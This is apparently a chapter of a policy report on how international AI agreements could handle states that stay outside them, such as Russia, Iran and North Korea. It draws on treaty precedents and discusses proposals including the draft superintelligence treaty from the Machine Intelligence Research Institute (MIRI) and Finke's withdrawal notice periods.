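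Russia did not help draft the Council of Europe's AI convention, because the Council had expelled it in March 2022. A state that took no part in the drafting can join only by invitation, and every existing party has to agree, so any one of them could keep Russia out.

The Political Declaration is open to any state, but Russia, Iran and North Korea have not endorsed it. Open accession doesn't address Russia's complaint, which is about who wrote the text. A promise to reopen the wording for newcomers would address it better, though existing members would risk losing what they had already agreed.

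### Making it costly to stay out

The Montreal Protocol limits CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals once common in refrigerators and aerosols. Its members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting CFCs to them in 1993. A country outside the protocol therefore lost customers and suppliers, and it lost more each time another country joined. By 2009 every UN member had joined.

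The trade limits were not the only reason the agreement succeeded. Chemical companies were already developing substitutes. China and India held out until 1990, when the rich members agreed to a fund that would help poorer countries switch, and the fund later paid for projects in North Korea. When Russia said in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, the other members restricted its exports, and foreign donors helped pay to close its CFC factories. Russia stopped production at the end of 2000, and it is hard to say whether the export restrictions or the aid mattered more.

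The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule, which seems to have influenced the United States. The American chemical industry warned that it could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, five days before it took effect.

North Korea, which sold few chemicals abroad, did not join despite the rule. South Korea's defence ministry estimates that the North has 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. In 2017 attackers killed Kim Jong Un's half-brother with the nerve agent VX at a Malaysian airport, and the United States held North Korea responsible.

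There is also some broader evidence for trade penalties. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) cites Steven Hoffman and colleagues' study of many treaties, which found that those with enforcement linked to trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. This doesn't prove that the penalties caused the success, because governments may agree to them mainly when they already care a great deal about the problem.

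### Thresholds and escape clauses

Some treaties take effect only once enough states have joined. In the earlier example, a four-member agreement collapsed because one member bordered an outsider. A threshold of five members would have kept even that border state in, because it would have gained 4 × 2 − 5 − 2 = 1.

If a treaty can take effect only after particular countries ratify it, each of them can block it by staying outside. The nuclear test-ban treaty has never taken effect because it lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it requires, including those of Russia, Iran, North Korea and the United States. The treaty has still been of some use, since its monitoring network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

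A threshold can also give a reluctant country bargaining power, even if the treaty does not name that country. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases could take effect only after industrialised countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 emissions ratified it. After the United States refused to ratify, the others could not reach that figure without Russia. In May 2004 the EU agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and Russia ratified the protocol that November.

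Russia could stop a military AI treaty from taking effect if the treaty required its ratification. Letting the treaty take effect once a set number of states had ratified it would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't reassure Poland, which is worried about Russia in particular.

An escape clause deals with that worry more directly by letting members relax a limit if an outsider exceeds it. In the London Naval Treaty of 1936, Britain, the United States and France limited battleships to 35,000 tons. They included an escape clause because Japan had walked out of the talks. In 1938 Japan was building bigger ships but refused to confirm or deny it, and the members raised their limit to 45,000 tons.

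The clause let them stay in the treaty without falling behind, but they gave up much of the restraint they had agreed on. The rest ended a year later, when war broke out.

A similar clause could let Ukraine suspend a rule requiring human approval of each strike for as long as it was fighting an army that ignored the rule. But the rule would then lapse in the wars where it mattered most. It would also be hard to tell when the clause applied, because autonomous targeting is easier to hide than a battleship, and captured drones don't show how often they pick their own targets.

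### Separate channels with a rival

Rivals can cooperate on one danger without agreeing on anything else. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

Russia has kept some narrow channels of communication open during its war in Ukraine. In March 2022 the American and Russian armed forces set up a line to avoid accidental clashes. A year later Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, but said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. Arms Control Today's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024), an interview with the American official Mallory Stewart, adds that experts from the five permanent members of the Security Council were still meeting, with Russia in the chair. Stewart thought that was a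 good sign but wanted more substance.

Broader talks fared worse. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, said Washington was willing to talk to Russia and China about arms control without preconditions. In September the United States sent Moscow a note suggesting what might come after New START. Russia rejected it three months later because of American support for Ukraine, according to Stewart.

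Russia's position later softened a little. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same, although American weapons were still reaching Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026.

The newest channel is between the United States and China. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a line for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

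Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wanted the US and China to be able to use the AI line to warn each other promptly about serious incidents involving their own models. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the line or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

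A similar line with Russia could cover a drone that strays into Poland or a warning system that malfunctions. Setting it up would not require inviting Russia to REAIM or agreeing on what "responsible" means. Judging by its record, Russia might accept such a line while refusing wider talks.

Iran and the United States have no embassies in each other's capitals, but they have passed messages through Switzerland, including after the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020. North Korea is the hardest of the three to reach. In April 2023 it stopped answering South Korea's routine calls.

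These channels can prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a war. They don't require states to test weapons or keep a person in control of them, so they cover only a small part of what the REAIM texts are for.

### Taking the text to a larger body

A small group can also take its ideas to a body where the outsiders have a seat, as the Dutch and South Korean hosts did with General Assembly resolutions 79/239 and 80/58. The United States had already done this with anti-satellite missiles. In April 2022 it promised not to carry out tests that destroy satellites and scatter debris in orbit. That December the General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on every state to make the same promise, with Russia, China and Iran among those against.

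Stewart said in April 2024 that 37 countries had made a national commitment or passed some kind of domestic law. That is about a quarter of the number that had voted for the resolution. The subject also suits a voluntary pledge better than military AI does, because other countries can see a missile launch and track the debris but can't see whether an army has tested its software.

The G20, a group of large economies, produced a more encouraging result in 2019, when its members endorsed AI principles taken almost word for word from the OECD recommendation. Russia, which belongs to the G20 but not the OECD, accepted them. The principles include "responsible stewardship" and explainability, two ideas that Russia now resists for military AI.

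The G20 principles were an easy case because they were voluntary and about civilian technology, and Russia could have refused them. Still, they show that Russia will sometimes accept a text that a Western club wrote if it comes through a body where Russia has a seat. Iran and North Korea don't belong to the G20.

### Certifying countries

Proposals for stricter AI agreements usually discuss states that refuse to join. Trager and colleagues published an influential early proposal of this kind in August 2023, a month after *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) briefly suggested something similar.

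Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would qualify if it had adequate rules for the most advanced civilian AI and enforced them. Members would refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

The model comes partly from aviation. The United States can bar a country's airlines if its regulators fall short of international safety standards, so even a government that cares little about safety has a reason to meet them.

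Trager and colleagues also suggest certifying only countries that apply these trade restrictions themselves. Governments often fail to punish a violator because each would rather leave it to others. Under this rule, they would have to make an effort to avoid punishing it. The weakness is that every member's incentive to take part depends on access to the large markets. If a country with a large market left, others might follow.

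The plan would be easier for poor countries than it first appears, since the new organization could inspect companies on a government's behalf. But Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to stop at a border than physical goods. They also leave out military AI, where they expect slower progress, so their plan might affect what a Russian bank could sell abroad but wouldn't cover Russian military drones.

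### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that believes superintelligent AI could kill everyone, proposed a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban using more than 10²⁴ calculations to train any model, and require supervision of every cluster of more than 16 leading chips, or the equivalent.

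Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The draft therefore has severe rules for outsiders:

- they could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them;
- members could impose sanctions on a state that was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it had joined;
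- as a last resort, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or attack its data centres.

Under the draft agreement, a country leaving would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Even among members, the draft restricts sales of chip-making equipment more tightly than sales of chips. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, an online version of the text from If Anyone Builds It, explains the worry that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw.

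The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that states outside the coalition would strain it even if they never came close to superintelligence. Members would have to pay to monitor these states, researchers might move to them, and their companies could undercut competitors that had to follow the rules. The team also proposes that the coalition reward states for joining, for example by letting them use its computers for beneficial purposes.

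Cutting off Russia's chip supply would stop it from catching up with the leading developers, but not from breaking the draft's limit of 10²⁴ calculations. Yandex's Chervonenkis supercomputer could perform that many in about two months at 40 per cent of its top speed. The coalition would still have to persuade Russia to put this existing machine under supervision.

The threat of force is also much more believable against some countries than others. The draft's precedents include the Stuxnet software that damaged Iranian centrifuges and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but Russia and North Korea have them, and bombing a Russian data centre could start the kind of war that arms control exists to prevent. Scher and colleagues consider superintelligence about as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange, so they might accept that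 risk. They acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist yet, and few governments today share their view of the danger.

They are also frank about North Korea, which left the NPT and went on building nuclear weapons in spite of UN sanctions.

### How quickly should members be able to leave?

Proposals from 2026 also have to allow for states that stay outside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) includes a possible treaty with international inspectors, modelled on the NPT or the Chemical Weapons Convention. It cites Belfield's proposal for a "Secure Chips Agreement", which would do for the best AI chips what the NPT does for nuclear weapons.

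*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) works out what a member should be able to do when an outsider catches up. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit the computing power used in training, while some much less capable states have stayed out. Russia would fit that description.

Suppose one of those states obtains enough chips to match the members and starts to build a data centre. The fastest builders so far have needed about four months. Finke therefore recommends that members be able to withdraw with four months' notice, so they are free to respond by the time the data centre is ready. If an outsider could build faster, the notice period would have to be shorter.

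Under the MIRI draft's 12-month period, a member would still be bound for eight months after the rival's data centre opened. Scher and colleagues rely on the coalition to stop the outsider instead. Finke's version is safer for a member that doubts the coalition would act, but it makes the agreement easier to abandon. A Russian construction site might be enough to start a round of withdrawals, even if Russia never trained a dangerous model there.

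### What is left to withhold?

Any plan that penalizes states for staying out can work only if the members control something those states want and can't get elsewhere, and joining is the way to get it. States already under heavy sanctions have less to lose by staying out.

A government's incentive to join an agreement depends on how much joining would improve its position, rather than how harshly members treat outsiders. Suppose that a government would lose 5 by accepting an agreement's restraints, and that members deny outsiders chips and trade worth 8. A government with normal trade would join, because it would lose 8 by staying out. But if sanctions imposed for other reasons have already taken away 6 of the 8, and would stay in place after the government joined, joining would save it only 2, less than the 5 it would lose. It would join if membership restored all 8.

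Iran's dealings with the Financial Action Task Force fit this pattern. In 2016, a few months after the nuclear deal lifted many sanctions, Iran promised to tighten its rules on money laundering, and the task force suspended its countermeasures. The United States left the deal in 2018 and brought its sanctions back. Iran did not finish the reforms, and the task force fully restored the countermeasures in 2020. Some Iranian politicians had opposed the reforms from the start, but the return of sanctions strengthened their argument.

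Outsiders can also look for another supplier. The Montreal Protocol's trade limits worked partly because nearly all the large CFC producers were members. For AI, the most important alternative supplier is China. The MIRI team argues that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, no other country could make the best AI hardware. If China stayed out, Russia and Iran could buy hardware from it, although Chinese chips are not as good as the best American designs.

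For now the United States and China seem to be building separate groups. In August 2026, *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc 2026) reported on a draft American letter warning 35 countries that had joined US-led initiatives on AI and its supply chains that they could not also join China's AI framework. The letter might still change before Washington sent it, according to a Reuters report carried by the Jerusalem Post. If countries have to choose, a state that one group shuts out can turn to the other.

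Access to technology might still persuade Iran to join, since it has complained more about unequal access than about the summits. But to make a serious offer, the United States would have to relax its sanctions only months after bombing the country. Russia wants chips too, but the governments that cut off its supply over the war in Ukraine are unlikely to restore it in exchange for a signature on an AI agreement.
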